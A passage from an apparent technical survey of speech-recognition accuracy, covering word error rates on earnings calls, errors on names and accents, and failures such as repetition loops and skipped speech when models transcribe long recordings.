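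Their solution is to predict the unfamiliar score from both benchmarks together, fitting a plane instead of a line. In another of their comparisons, this reduced an apparent advantage of 3.9 points to 0.6. Doing the same for speech would require a second benchmark of audio similar to Whisper's training data. Whisper's 16.5-point advantage might shrink considerably under such a test, though its transcripts of telephone calls and meetings would contain just as few errors as before. A smaller advantage would suggest that Whisper's accuracy on these recordings comes less from a special ability to handle unfamiliar audio than from having trained on similar audio.

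### Commercial systems on real calls

By 2020 the best research systems had WERs of 2% to 3% on standard datasets. In *WER we are and WER we think we are* (2020), Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues argued that such figures gave a false picture of how well speech recognition worked. They ran three commercial systems on 50 call-centre conversations and found WERs of 16.5% to 19.2%. The calls covered five domains: travel bookings, finance, telecoms and two types of insurance. WERs were highest for travel bookings, at 21% to 22%, and lowest for one of the insurance types, at 14% to 17%. The researchers suggested that booking and telecoms calls were hard to transcribe because more of their sentences contained dates, times, sums of money, places and product names.

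The same systems had WERs of 10% to 12% on Switchboard and 16% to 19% on CallHome, two old public sets of telephone conversations. These rates were about double the best published results. Szymański and colleagues gave two reasons. Researchers usually give the system speech that has already been cut into segments, while these systems had to find the speech in five-minute pieces of audio. Research systems also often use a language model built from the same dataset's training transcripts. The call-centre conversations were barely harder than CallHome, so the large gap from the published figures came more from how researchers ran their tests than from real business calls being especially difficult. Nobody else can check the figures, because the recordings are private and the paper doesn't name the systems.

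In the 2021 Earnings-21 paper, Del Rio and colleagues named the systems they tested and published the audio. Google had a word error rate of 17.8%, Amazon 17.0%, Speechmatics 16.0% and Microsoft 15.8%. Rev's own two models had 13.2% and 12.8%. An open model trained on LibriSpeech had 60.5%.

Rev's team had expected a smaller difference. They suggested that it arose because telephone and webcast audio differs greatly from audiobook recordings, and because the other systems had trained on far more data. Rev's models had used 30,000 and 10,000 hours, compared with 960 for the LibriSpeech model. The model with 10,000 hours was slightly more accurate than the one with 30,000, but the two also had different architectures. Length may also have contributed, since the recordings were whole calls rather than short clips.

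Unfamiliar vocabulary seems to be a smaller part of the problem for the LibriSpeech model. It got 44.0% of the words in dates wrong and 40.1% of those in ordinals such as "third", although audiobooks are full of such words. Its average WER across all the categories of names, dates and numbers was 55.9%, slightly lower than its WER for the calls as a whole. If vocabulary were the main problem, the model would have done much better on ordinary words than on company names. It did badly on everything, which fits the first explanation, unfamiliar audio, but would also fit a failure to handle long recordings.

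### Names, dates and organisations

For the stronger systems, the type of word made a much bigger difference. Del Rio and colleagues used their entity labels to calculate an entity WER for each category, dividing the number of errors on words in that category by the number of reference words in it.

| System in 2021 | All words | Dates | Organisations | People's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 17.8 | 9.8 | 35.9 | 48.2 |
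| Amazon | 17.0 | 7.8 | 39.9 | 46.6 |
| Microsoft | 15.8 | 5.0 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Speechmatics | 16.0 | 6.5 | 44.3 | 51.7 |
| Rev, Kaldi model | 13.2 | 5.5 | 32.5 | 46.8 |
| Rev, ESPnet model | 12.8 | 5.1 | 36.0 | 50.1 |
| LibriSpeech model | 60.5 | 44.0 | 74.7 | 79.7 |

All the systems except the LibriSpeech model got 45% to 52% of the words in people's names wrong, compared with 5% to 10% of the words in dates. Dates follow a few patterns and occur often in training data. Names are far more varied, and many occur rarely or never, so a model that relies on how often word sequences appeared in training tends to replace them with something more common. Some names, such as "Jon" and "John", also can't be told apart by sound, and an entity WER counts the wrong spelling as an error.

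Overall WER does not reliably predict these errors. Rev's ESPnet model was the most accurate overall but was worse on people's names than the models from Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

Overall WER barely reflects errors on names, partly because names are a small share of the words. In *RECOVER*, Kumar and Sachdeva (2026) counted 6,535 words in the listed names of people, organisations and products in Earnings-21, or 1.75% of the transcripts. Whisper large-v3 got about 16% of them wrong. Correcting all of those errors would lower its overall WER by less than 0.3 percentage points, though a reader would notice the improvement.

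### Whether the gap on names has narrowed

Kumar and Sachdeva cut the 44 calls into clips of about a minute and ran Whisper and four commercial systems on them. Their results allow a rough comparison with 2021.

| System in 2026 | All words | Listed people, organisations and products |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Transcribe (Amazon) | 9.1 | 23.0 |
| Speechmatics | 10.1 | 16.5 |
| AssemblyAI | 11.7 | 13.7 |
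| Whisper large-v3 | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Deepgram | 14.7 | 13.9 |

These systems got 14% to 23% of the words in names wrong, compared with 33% to 44% for organisations and 45% to 52% for people in 2021. The drop is large enough that it probably reflects real progress, even though the categories, the scoring program and the length of the audio all changed, and later models may have trained on the calls, which have been public since 2021. Speechmatics has also narrowed the gap between names and other words. Its WER for people's names was about three times its overall WER in 2021, and its WER for names in 2026 was 1.6 times its overall WER. Amazon has improved on names and overall, but its error rate on names is still about two and a half times its overall rate.

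Amazon's system has the lowest overall WER of the five but the highest on names. Deepgram's has nearly the lowest WER on names but the highest overall, possibly because it tends to leave out "um" and "uh", which the verbatim references include. *RECOVER* also combined the transcripts of all five systems, using a language model and a list of the correct names, and reduced the WER on names to 7.4%, so the systems evidently miss different names.

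Less common names remain much harder to recognize. Durmus, Cen and colleagues (2026) selected 15-second clips from Earnings-22 that contain the names of people, companies or products for *Contextual Earnings-22*. They argue that WER on standard tests is close to its limit, while recognizing these names is far from solved. Without help, one system transcribed "Julien Quenouille from Exane" as "Julien Dunnoir, Ray Sain". Another wrote the Indian company Sify as "SIFI".

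In *TurboBias 2.0* (Bataev, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2026), a recent NVIDIA transducer got 51% of the names in these clips exactly right using beam search, a decoding method that keeps several possible transcripts open at once. Whisper large-v3 found 79% of the listed names in the Earnings-21 clips. The models differ, but the choice of clips may also contribute to the gap, since the companies in Earnings-22 come from 27 countries and Durmus and colleagues deliberately picked clips that contain names.

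The NVIDIA model finds many more names if it receives them in advance. Bataev and colleagues gave it a list of names for each call and raised the score of any partial transcript that matched an entry. The share of names it found rose from 51% to 83%, while overall WER fell only from 14.0% to 12.6%. These results are somewhat optimistic because Durmus and colleagues built the lists from the transcripts, which ensured that they included every name. A user working from a guest list or a press release would not have all the names. Supplying names can also cause errors. When Durmus and colleagues gave Whisper large-v3-turbo the name "Sify", the model left out most of the clip and wrote the name more than a dozen times.

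People find these names hard too. Durmus and colleagues corrected words in 29.5% of the clips in an overlapping part of the data. For example, Rev's transcribers had written "BRI Benelexa" for the brokerage BRI Danareksa. Some of the errors that earlier studies counted against the models were therefore probably errors in the reference transcripts.

Trinh, He and Whitehill (2025), in *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision*, collected 45 hours of MIT courses and found that error rates on names and specialist terms remained high. Revising the transcripts with a language model reduced those errors by up to 30%. In *OSynth* (2026), a benchmark of meetings, about two thirds of one transcription system's errors were confused names, numbers or acronyms. A list of workplace jargon recovered some of the names and acronyms but helped less with numbers,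 which such lists rarely contain.

Long recordings can also help a model get names right, since speakers often repeat them. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives examples in which the model uses earlier parts of the recording. In one, it wrote "softmap" when it had only the current segment, but "softmax", a machine learning term, when it also had an earlier passage containing the word. These examples are selected successes, and they don't show how often an earlier mistake spreads in the same way.

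WER can also be a poor guide to ranking systems outside earnings calls. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) tested 19 systems on spoken items that have to be exactly right, such as numbers and measurements. The rank correlation between WER and exact matches was −0.28, where −1 would mean that systems with lower WER always had more exact matches. The system with the lowest WER came twelfth on exact matches, and even the best systems got at least one item wrong in 31% of the segments.

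### Industries and their vocabulary

A specialist subject should raise the error rate through its vocabulary, but this is hard to demonstrate with earnings calls. In Earnings-21, industrial goods had the highest WER for every system, which Del Rio and colleagues attribute to one very difficult recording. Technology came next, at 14% to 21% for the commercial and Rev systems, compared with 10% to 16% for utilities. But the systems' output for technology calls was missing long stretches of text, which could account for over 40% of the errors in a file. Leaving out a whole passage is a different problem from not knowing a specialist word. With so few calls per sector, a couple of such omissions can determine the ranking.

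Jiang and colleagues published figures for four industries in Earnings25, using NVIDIA's Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v2, a transducer.

| Industry | WER with capitals and punctuation (%) | WER without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All full calls | 10.8 | 6.4 |
| Biotech | 15.4 | 10.3 |
| Pharma | 15.3 | 10.3 |
| Crude oil and natural gas | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Health care software | 13.0 | 7.8 |

Biotech and pharma calls are full of drug names, and Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to dense terminology. Formatting isn't the main cause, because the gap remains after capitals and punctuation are removed. But each figure comes from only two or three calls, although the full set contains nine biotech calls, so one speaker with a bad connection could raise the average as much as the drug names do. Jiang and colleagues call the table illustrative and not a ranking.

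Their larger comparison supports an effect of vocabulary less strongly than they suggest. They found that WER was slightly higher on the 290 segments, which give rare industries equal weight, than on the full calls, and attributed this to unusual terms. Whisper large-v2 scored 15.3% on the segments and 14.0% on the full calls. When capitals and punctuation were ignored, its scores were 8.5% and 8.4%, and Parakeet's were also almost equal. Most of the apparent effect of rare industries therefore comes from formatting. Rare terms may still matter in individual segments, but they barely changed the average here.

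### Recording quality

Leaving out the same difficult recording, Del Rio and colleagues also found that Earnings-21 recordings with higher sampling rates tended to have lower error rates, but the trend is uneven. Speechmatics, for example, had a WER of 14.4% at 44,100 Hz, 15.2% at 24,000 Hz, 12.6% at 22,050 Hz and 17.5% at 11,025 Hz.

The sampling rate can explain only part of this. Rev converted all audio to 16,000 Hz, which removes everything above 8,000 Hz, before giving it to its own models. Recordings at 22,050 Hz and 44,100 Hz therefore give those models the same range of frequencies, so any difference in error rate between the two groups must come from something else, such as the speakers, the telephone lines or how the files were compressed. Only the five calls at 11,025 Hz lack frequencies that the models could have used.

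Experiments that change the recording but keep the words give better evidence of how recording conditions affect errors. The AMI corpus has meetings recorded with both headsets and a more distant microphone. Moving to the distant microphone raised wav2vec 2.0's WER from 37.0% to 67.6% and Whisper's from 16.9% to 36.4%. Both error rates roughly doubled, so Whisper's varied training gave it a lower error rate with headsets but did not reduce the proportional increase caused by distance.

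Radford and colleagues also added noise to LibriSpeech recordings and compared Whisper with 14 models trained on LibriSpeech, two of which had also trained on other datasets. With very little noise, many of these models did better than Whisper. As the researchers added louder pub chatter, the models' performance fell faster than Whisper's, and all 14 did worse than Whisper once the speech had less than ten times the power of the noise. The readers and books were still familiar to these models, so noise alone was enough to put them behind Whisper.

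### Accents

Earnings-22 tested four commercial models and grouped the results by the region where each recorded company has its headquarters. Error rates were lowest for the English and Germanic regions and highest for the Asian region and the region covering France, Greece and Italy. Del Rio and colleagues suggest that Danish, German and Swedish executives may speak more slowly and clearly than native speakers.

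They then used Rev's newest model to check whether the differences could be due to chance. For each region, they pooled its calls with those of the English region and divided the pool at random 100,000 times. The p-value is the proportion of these divisions that produced a difference at least as large as the real one.

| Region compared with English | Calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 28 | 0.004 |
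| Other Romance | 13 | 0.012 |
| Spanish/Portuguese | 31 | 0.035 |
| Slavic | 10 | 0.148 |
| African | 5 | 0.264 |
| Germanic | 12 | 0.928 |

Three regions have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. However, making six comparisons increases the risk of a chance result, and a simple correction for this lowers the threshold to about 0.008. Only the Asian region's p-value is below that. The African region has only five calls, too few to detect anything but a very large difference, so its high p-value is not evidence that the model works well on Ghanaian and Nigerian accents.

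The words the models got wrong suggest that accent is at least part of the cause. In the Asian and Other Romance regions, the most frequent errors were mainly on ordinary words, such as "quarters", "part" and "grew". Elsewhere they were more often on names and special terms, such as "Reinhard", "Alejandro" and "Cyberpunk". If unfamiliar companies and products were the only difficulty in the Asian calls, the models should have transcribed the ordinary words more accurately.

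Speaking style also affects the error rate. Del Rio and colleagues found that in all seven regions, a broken-off word significantly affected how well the model recognised the words before and after it. Audiobook readers rarely break off a word, so tests like LibriSpeech hardly measure this problem.

In recent tests, the size of the accent gap depended heavily on the system. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) compared four groups of British accents in requests to financial voice assistants. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had WERs between 10.2% and 11.8% when it processed each recording whole. When it processed the audio in chunks, its WER on Scottish speech rose from 11.4% to 22.2%, while its WERs for the other groups were about 13%. The way a model is run can therefore cause an accent gap, as can its training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) compared models in order of release on minority varieties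 of English and describes the gaps as enduring. The comparison tracks the field's progress but cannot identify which changes helped, because the models differ in both training data and methods.

Labels for groups of speakers can also obscure the cause of a difference in error rate. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 8.2% for native English speakers in the Fair-Speech dataset and 3.8% for native Mandarin speakers. The native English speakers were disproportionately Black or Native American, and the paper attributes their higher WER to that. The ratio between the two groups' WERs was 2.2 with Whisper and 1.1 with Qwen3-ASR 1.7B. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, 25 dictated messages in a mostly South Asian accent had about the same WER as the others, but 16 of the 25 also had a fan running in the background, so the test can't separate the effect of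 the accent from that of the noise.

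## What happens when a recording is longer than the training examples

Unfamiliar speech raises the error rate even when test clips are short. An hour-long recording adds another mismatch because most ASR models are trained on examples of under 30 seconds, less than a hundredth of its length. Developers can either cut the recording into pieces about as long as the training examples or give the model far more audio at once than it had in training.

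### Three ways to transcribe an hour of audio

The simplest method splits the recording into fixed-length windows and feeds them to the model one after another. It needs only enough memory for one window, however long the recording is. But the model has no access to sound outside the window, so it can't use the first half hour to adapt to a speaker's accent or a bad microphone. Cuts at fixed intervals can also split a word, leaving too little of it in either window to recognise. Whisper's predicted timestamps help it avoid some of these cuts, but it then has to process the windows in order, and a wrong timestamp can make the program skip speech or transcribe it twice.

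Overlapping windows prevent many of the errors at the cuts. Chiu, Han and colleagues (2019) proposed a version of this in *A comparison of end-to-end models for long-form speech recognition*. Each window shares half its audio with the next, so the model transcribes every moment twice. A program aligns the two transcripts and, where they disagree, keeps the word farther from the edge of its window. A computer can process many windows at once because none depends on another, but it has twice as much audio to process. The model still has no information from beyond its window, and Koluguri and colleagues warn that merging can add errors when the model's output is poorly aligned with the audio.

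Transcribing the whole recording in one pass avoids both cuts and merging. The main obstacle is self-attention, in which the encoder compares each frame with every other frame. NVIDIA's Fast Conformer encoder produces a frame every 80 milliseconds, so 30 seconds of audio becomes 375 frames and an hour becomes 45,000. Each time the encoder performs self-attention, it makes about 2 billion comparisons over the full hour, or about 17 million in total if the hour is split into 120 windows of 30 seconds.

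Limited attention reduces memory use by comparing each frame only with its neighbours. In their 2023 comparison of architectures, Koluguri and colleagues used 128 frames, or about ten seconds, on each side. Information from further away can reach a frame only through several layers of the network, so the researchers also tested a global token, an extra position that exchanges information with every frame. The table shows the longest recording that each encoder could process in one pass on a graphics card with 48 GB of memory.

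| Encoder | How it combines frames | Longest recording |
|---|---|---|
| Conformer | Full attention | 12 minutes |
| Fast Conformer | Full attention | 23 minutes |
| ContextNet | Convolution, with a summary of the whole recording | 5.7 hours |
| Fast Conformer | Limited attention | 7.8 hours |
| QuartzNet2 | Convolution over neighbouring frames only | 13.6 hours |

A model that accepts a long recording may still transcribe it badly. QuartzNet2 had a WER of 23.1% on Earnings-21, compared with 13.8% for the best Fast Conformer.

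Better software has since relaxed the memory limit. *Beyond the Utterance* describes models trained on sequences of up to an hour with Flash Attention, which makes all the comparisons in blocks and never stores the full set. This saves memory without approximating the result, but the number of comparisons still grows with the square of the sequence length.

### The same talks, cut and in full

In 2022, Radford and colleagues tested speech recognition on the 11 TED-LIUM talks and the CORAAL interviews, both as short segments and in full, which comes close to a controlled test of length. The last row shows HuBERT, a model similar to wav2vec 2.0.

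| Model | Type | TED-LIUM, segments | TED-LIUM, full talks | CORAAL, segments | CORAAL, full interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Conformer, extra large | Transducer | 4.3 | 5.3 | 19.9 | 38.9 |
| NVIDIA Conformer, large | CTC | 4.4 | 4.0 | 13.5 | 25.1 |
| Whisper large-v2 | Encoder-decoder | 4.0 | 3.5 | 16.2 | 19.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | CTC | 10.5 | 10.1 | 35.6 | 43.5 |
| HuBERT Large | CTC | 8.4 | 8.1 | 32.0 | 37.9 |

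On TED-LIUM, the transducer made about a quarter more errors on full talks, while the CTC models and Whisper made slightly fewer. In the full results, none of the scores for the seven versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT changed by more than 0.4 points.

Whisper improved on the full talks because the researchers used several extra decoding rules there. On the segments, it always chose the most probable next token. When it used only that method on the full talks, its WER was 3.95%, compared with 4.0% on the segments, so length made almost no difference.

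The transducer's result is harder to interpret because Radford and colleagues don't state how they ran it, though they do state that they ran NVIDIA's CTC model on buffered pieces of audio. The transducer's extra errors may be due to length if it received whole talks, or to joining the pieces together if it didn't. The two NVIDIA models also differ in size.

Koluguri and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on the same talks, giving every model the full recording in one pass.

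| Encoder | Output method | Segments, WER (%) | Full talks, WER (%) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuartzNet2 | CTC | 6.57 | 6.67 | 0.10 |
| QuartzNet2 | Transducer | 6.50 | 7.31 | 0.81 |
| Fast Conformer, limited attention | CTC | 5.01 | 5.64 | 0.63 |
| Fast Conformer, limited attention | Transducer | 4.42 | 5.88 | 1.46 |
| Fast Conformer, fine-tuned, with global token | CTC | 4.89 | 5.53 | 0.64 |
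| Fast Conformer, fine-tuned, with global token | Transducer | 3.97 | 4.98 | 1.01 |

The transducer's WER rose more in every pair. In QuartzNet2, both output methods share one jointly trained encoder, so the encoder can't explain the difference between them. Some of the increase for all the models may come from the reference transcripts omitting some of the speech within the talks.

Koluguri and colleagues conclude that CTC is more robust on long audio. *Hearing to Translate* (2025), a comparison of speech translation systems, used the CTC version of an open model called OWSM 4.0 partly for this reason. But a model whose errors increase less on long recordings can still make more errors overall. After fine-tuning with limited attention and a global token, NVIDIA's transducer was more accurate than its CTC counterpart on full talks. Its lead was larger on full CORAAL interviews, where its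 error rate was 28.8% against 35.2% for CTC. The transducer's main disadvantage was speed. It took about 43 times as long as CTC on a 100-minute recording.

In Radford's table, the transducer's WER on CORAAL almost doubles from the segments to the full interviews, but length is probably not the main reason. A script from a project called FairSpeech selected the segments, and the full recordings also contain the rest of the interviews, including pauses and overlapping speech. Every model with both scores did worse on the full interviews. WER rose by 6 to 9 points for the seven wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models, whose scores had hardly changed on TED-LIUM, and by almost 12 for NVIDIA's CTC model. The transducer's WER rose by 7 points more than the CTC model's. That difference may reflect a weakness on long input, but this comparison can't establish that.

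### Attention decoders that stop too early or not at all

Encoder-decoder models can fail much more severely on longer input. In a 2019 comparison, Chiu and colleagues trained several models on 125,000 hours of extracts from YouTube videos, each extract no longer than about 17 seconds, and tested them on 296 videos lasting two to nine minutes. The first column of results is for audio cut only at silences, which left some pieces several minutes long.

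| Model | Cut at silences, WER (%) | Also cut at 16 seconds | Overlapping 16-second windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention decoder | 67.1 | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| Attention decoder restricted to moving forward | 18.8 | 13.6 | 12.5 |
| Transducer | 12.0 | 13.2 | 11.9 |

Deletions accounted for 63.2 of the standard decoder's 67.1 points, because it transcribed only part of each long piece. Standard attention can draw on any part of the audio at every step, and nothing forces it to move from beginning to end. Chiu and colleagues argue that it easily moves out of order on a long sequence. The restricted decoder in the table, the best of four that they tried, did far better because its point of attention could only move forward, as a transducer does by design.

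Cutting the recordings into pieces fixed the attention decoder's failures but raised the transducer's WER by 10%, because the transducer could already handle the longer audio and lost context at the cuts. Overlapping windows removed that loss.

Swietojanski, Li and colleagues (2025), at Apple, identified a less obvious cause in *Segmental Attention Decoding With Long Form Acoustic Encodings*. The operation that connects the decoder to the encoder ignores the order of the encoded frames, so the decoder can tell where a frame belongs only if the frame itself carries information about its position. In a short clip, frames near the edges have little audio on one side, which leaves a pattern that the decoder can learn to use. This pattern disappears when the encoder processes a continuous recording.

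In one experiment, a decoder transcribed the same segments of TED talks under two conditions. When the encoder processed each segment separately, the word error rate was 5.1%. When the encoder also processed the surrounding audio, the rate was 295%. In the second condition, the decoder rarely produced the token that ends a segment, so it transcribed the same stretch repeatedly until it reached a preset limit. Segment length can't have caused the errors, since it was the same in both conditions.

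Training on joined segments of up to two and a half minutes left the WER at 295%. The researchers then tried two additions to this training:

| Change in training | WER with surrounding audio (%) |
|---|---|
| Joined segments only | 295 |
| Plus explicit position codes for each frame | 145 |
| Plus surrounding audio during training | 40.3 |
| Plus both | 5.0 |

The position codes alone weren't enough, probably because the decoder could still rely on the edges of its training clips. With both changes, the WER on continuous audio was almost the same as on separately encoded segments. On full Earnings-21 calls, the best version of Apple's smaller model had a WER of 12.1%, close to the 12.5% for a similarly sized Whisper model.

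### Transducers that output too many blanks

The transducer's good result in 2019 did not hold for longer videos. In *RNN-T Models Fail to Generalize to Out-of-Domain Audio*, Chiu, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) trained a transducer on YouTube clips of up to 15 seconds and tested it on 87 videos of up to 30 minutes, where its WER was 22.3%. Deletions increased as training went on, which suggested that the model was overfitting, or adapting too closely to its training examples.

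The researchers trained the whole model for 50,000 steps and then continued training only some parts to find which one was responsible. The problem persisted whenever they kept training the encoder. They repeated this with a smaller transducer for live transcription, trained on short voice searches and tested on synthetic audiobook speech lasting about a minute. Its WER was 45.1% when they kept training all parts and 14.0% when they kept training only the part that processes earlier output.

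They also examined how the deletions arise. They took one badly transcribed video and gave the model its first 10 seconds, then its first 11, and so on up to 29. The encoder processes audio in both directions, so the length of the clip can affect even the first frames. Early in training, the model gave blanks a similar probability at the start of the clip whatever its length. Later in training, this probability varied widely for clips longer than 15 seconds, the maximum length of the training examples.

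Blanks matter because beam search keeps only a few transcripts at a time. If blanks become too probable, an empty transcript can outscore the correct one. The search then drops the correct one and can't recover it. In one example, the search began with the speaker's words but ended with frequent phrases from the training data, including "subscribe", which nobody said in the video.

A transducer trained on LibriSpeech had a WER of 3.2% on LibriSpeech's own test clips but 99.8% on 119 YouTube videos of two to ten minutes, where it deleted nearly all of the words. The researchers then split the audio into 16-second windows with a two-second overlap and used the time of each word to merge the transcripts. The overlap adds only about 14% to the audio that the model has to process. They also ran the same test on the transducer trained on YouTube clips.

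| Training data | Full videos, WER (%) | Overlapping windows, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube clips | 10.6 | 9.7 |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks | 99.8 | 33.0 |

Length alone did little harm to the YouTube model on these videos. With short windows, the LibriSpeech model had a WER of 33.0% on unfamiliar speech, mostly because it substituted words that sound similar. The combination of length and unfamiliar speech was far worse than either one alone. The two models have different encoders, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it suggests that researchers can't estimate the combined effect by adding the separate effects.

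Measures against overfitting also helped. The researchers added random noise to the model's weights, hid parts of the training audio and varied the encoder's starting state. On the videos of up to 30 minutes, this reduced the YouTube model's WER from 22.3% to 14.8%. Similar measures reduced the voice-search model's WER from 67.0% to 25.3% on the shorter videos, though its WER on voice searches rose slightly, from 4.9% to 5.1%. Overlapping windows worked better for the LibriSpeech model because it was already failing early in its training.

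### Training on longer or more varied speech

More diverse training data can reduce errors on long recordings even if the examples stay short, as Narayanan, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Recognizing long-form speech using streaming end-to-end models*. On long calls to a call centre, more diverse data lowered the word error rate (WER) by 40%. Simulating long recordings during training, by carrying over the model's internal state from one short example to another, lowered it by a further 27%. On a synthetic long-form test, diverse data alone lowered the WER by 90%, and adding the simulation brought no further gain.

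The more direct remedy is to train on longer examples. Drexler Fox and colleagues rebuilt long stretches of speech from three datasets, cut them into 30-second pieces and added these to the original short segments. On long test recordings, their transducer's WER fell from 6.1% to 5.7% on TED-LIUM and from 17.1% to 16.4% on GigaSpeech. Their encoder-decoder model improved much more, because it deleted far fewer words, but its WER was still much higher than the transducer's. They ran both models on overlapping pieces, so these results don't show how either would handle a whole recording at once.

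On VoxPopuli, the same approach raised the transducer's WER from 19.3% to 29.8%. Some of the transcripts added for training were heavily edited, with words in a different order from the speech. Drexler Fox and colleagues suspect that these transcripts harmed the transducer's training, because transducers are designed for transcripts that keep the spoken word order.

It is less clear how much longer the training examples should be. In *Longer is (Not Necessarily) Stronger*, Koluguri, Bartley and colleagues (2024) trained versions of a 1.1-billion-parameter Fast Conformer on examples of up to 20, 40 and 60 seconds and tested them on pieces of Earnings-21 averaging 17 minutes. With capitals and punctuation included, the WERs were 20.0%, 19.0% and 18.9%. With both ignored, increasing the limit from 20 to 40 seconds lowered the WER by about half a point, and increasing it to 60 brought almost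 no further improvement. The researchers added the longer examples to the shorter ones, so even the small improvement may partly come from having more data. Training on complete sentences instead of fragments had a larger effect, lowering the WER with capitals and punctuation from 24.9% to 20.0% without longer examples.

*Beyond the Utterance* found that much longer context improved accuracy. Flynn and Ragni trained separate CTC models on podcasts cut to ten different lengths, from 10 seconds to an hour. Cutting audio into longer pieces leaves fewer edges, where accuracy is worse, so a simple comparison would favour longer pieces even if the model made no use of distant audio. They therefore ran each model in ways that gave every prediction context on both sides. Error rates still fell as context increased to 21.8 minutes, by up to 14.2% compared with 10 seconds.

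Longer context helped most where the test speech differed most from the training data. On familiar speech, context beyond 20 to 82 seconds brought no meaningful benefit. This may explain why the NVIDIA models stopped improving at 40 seconds. Their training data included earnings calls from SPGISpeech, so the test calls were somewhat familiar.

Flynn and Ragni's tests with artificial recordings indicate that the models use both the sound and the words of distant passages, although their use of the words seems fairly simple. Long context can therefore partly compensate for unfamiliar speech if the model has learned to use it. Models did not learn reliably when training began with pieces longer than 20 to 30 seconds, so the researchers started with five-second pieces and repeatedly doubled the length.

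### Language models as decoders

By 2026, several recognisers that use a large language model as their decoder can accept an hour or more of audio. *LongCap* (2026), a paper on describing long recordings, reports that VibeVoice-ASR takes up to 60 minutes in one pass and MOSS takes up to 90. The *VIBEVOICE-ASR Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model compresses each second of audio into 7.5 representations, so an hour becomes 27,000, which fit into the context window of a modern language model. Whisper's encoder produces 50 per second, which would be 180,000 for an hour.

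Some models encode long recordings in pieces. *WnW* (2026), which presents a way to save memory when running such models, describes how Mistral's Voxtral encodes separate 30-second windows and joins the results for the language model. The language model can then use speech from distant parts of the recording, although the encoder still processes each window on its own. The main English test in *WnW* is LibriSpeech-Long, made by joining neighbouring audiobook clips into recordings of up to four minutes, which is too short to reveal problems that begin after that point.

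*ParaASR* (2026) describes a model with a language-model decoder that transcribes up to 30 minutes in one pass. The paper reports an average WER of 3.70% on long-form tests and 3.68% on other English tests. The similar averages are encouraging, but the tests use different recordings, so they don't show that length has no effect on accuracy. The model produces several tokens at each step and at its fastest can process an hour's worth of audio in about 19 seconds. Other one-pass models are often slow. *Murmur* (2026) lists slow output alongside repetition failures as a weakness of the approach, and proposes a compromise between one-pass transcription and short windows.

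Speech systems that use a language model can still do worse on recordings longer than their training examples. In *FBK's Long-form SpeechLLMs for IWSLT 2026 Instruction Following*, Xie, Gaido and colleagues (2026) connected a speech encoder to a language model with 4 billion parameters for a translation competition. A version trained only on short speech did much worse on long recordings, so they continued its training on audiobook clips joined into recordings of up to ten minutes, together with long talks and videos for other tasks.

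The resulting model had a WER of 14.2% on 21 long talks when the researchers cut the audio every 30 seconds. When they instead used a neural network to find the speech and cut there, repeated text in two of the talks pushed the overall WER to 101.6%. Without those two talks, it was 15.8%. The extra training also made the model less accurate on short clips, with a WER of 13.6%, compared with 11.2% for the version trained only on short speech.

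## What goes wrong in long transcripts, and how averages hide it

Xie and colleagues reported an overall WER of 101.6% for 21 talks, but repeated text in two of them inflated that figure so much that it represents none of the talks. Errors in long recordings often cluster like this. Most of the transcript is usable, but at some point the model repeats a phrase hundreds of times, writes a sentence nobody said, or leaves out several minutes of speech.

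### Loops, invented text, skipped passages and lost words

In a repetition loop, the model writes the same phrase over and over. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SeamlessM4T, an encoder-decoder model. The speaker says that news of an album coincides with someone's departure from a band, but the transcript reads "The first is the oldest, which is also the oldest", followed by more repeats of "the oldest".

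Loops count mostly as insertions. Xie and colleagues published their error counts with and without the two looping talks, so subtraction gives the counts for those two. The talks contain 1,638 reference words. The model inserted 13,698 words, substituted 955 and deleted 17, for a WER of about 896%. The substitutions cover more than half of the reference words, so the loops seem to have replaced much of the real speech too.

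Invented text is harder to spot because it is often fluent. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) describe a clip in which the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got most of that right and then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) gives an example from a whole conversation in which a woman was describing her mother's death, and the transcript included a sentence about "My wife, whom I loved so much".

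An invented sentence counts as insertions when it follows a correct one, but it may add no insertions when it replaces what the speaker said. For example, Atwany and colleagues report that Whisper large-v3 transcribed "ripped ocean jumper" as "Thank you", which scores as two substitutions and a deletion.

A skipped passage produces a long run of deletions. Del Rio and colleagues found that many models left out large sections of the hardest call in Earnings-21. Skips alone can't push a recording's WER above 100%. Leaving out ten minutes of an hour-long call adds only about 17 percentage points, far less than a bad loop adds, although the reader may lose more information.

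Words lost at window edges are a smaller problem, but one that can recur throughout a recording. Suppose an executive says "we sold fifteen thousand units" and a window ends in the middle of "fifteen". The first window's transcript may end with "we sold" and the second's begin with "thousand units", which gives one deletion and a badly wrong figure. If the model tries to transcribe the fragments instead, it may produce a substitution, an insertion or both.

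Short windows also make it harder to tell who is speaking. *Murmur* tested VibeVoice-ASR on meetings recorded with headsets, using a version of WER that also counts words attributed to the wrong speaker. The error rate was 36.4% with 30-second windows and 24.1% with windows of five and a half minutes. The shorter windows reduced the accuracy of the words themselves much less.

### How researchers detect these failures

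The simplest method is to report the three kinds of error separately, dividing each count by the number of reference words. Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023) did this in *Distil-Whisper* and also counted repeated phrases. They built a smaller, faster version of Whisper large-v2 by keeping its encoder, cutting its decoder from 32 layers to two, and training the smaller model on the original's transcripts. They then tested both models on Earnings-21, Earnings-22, Meanwhile and Rev16, using overlapping windows.

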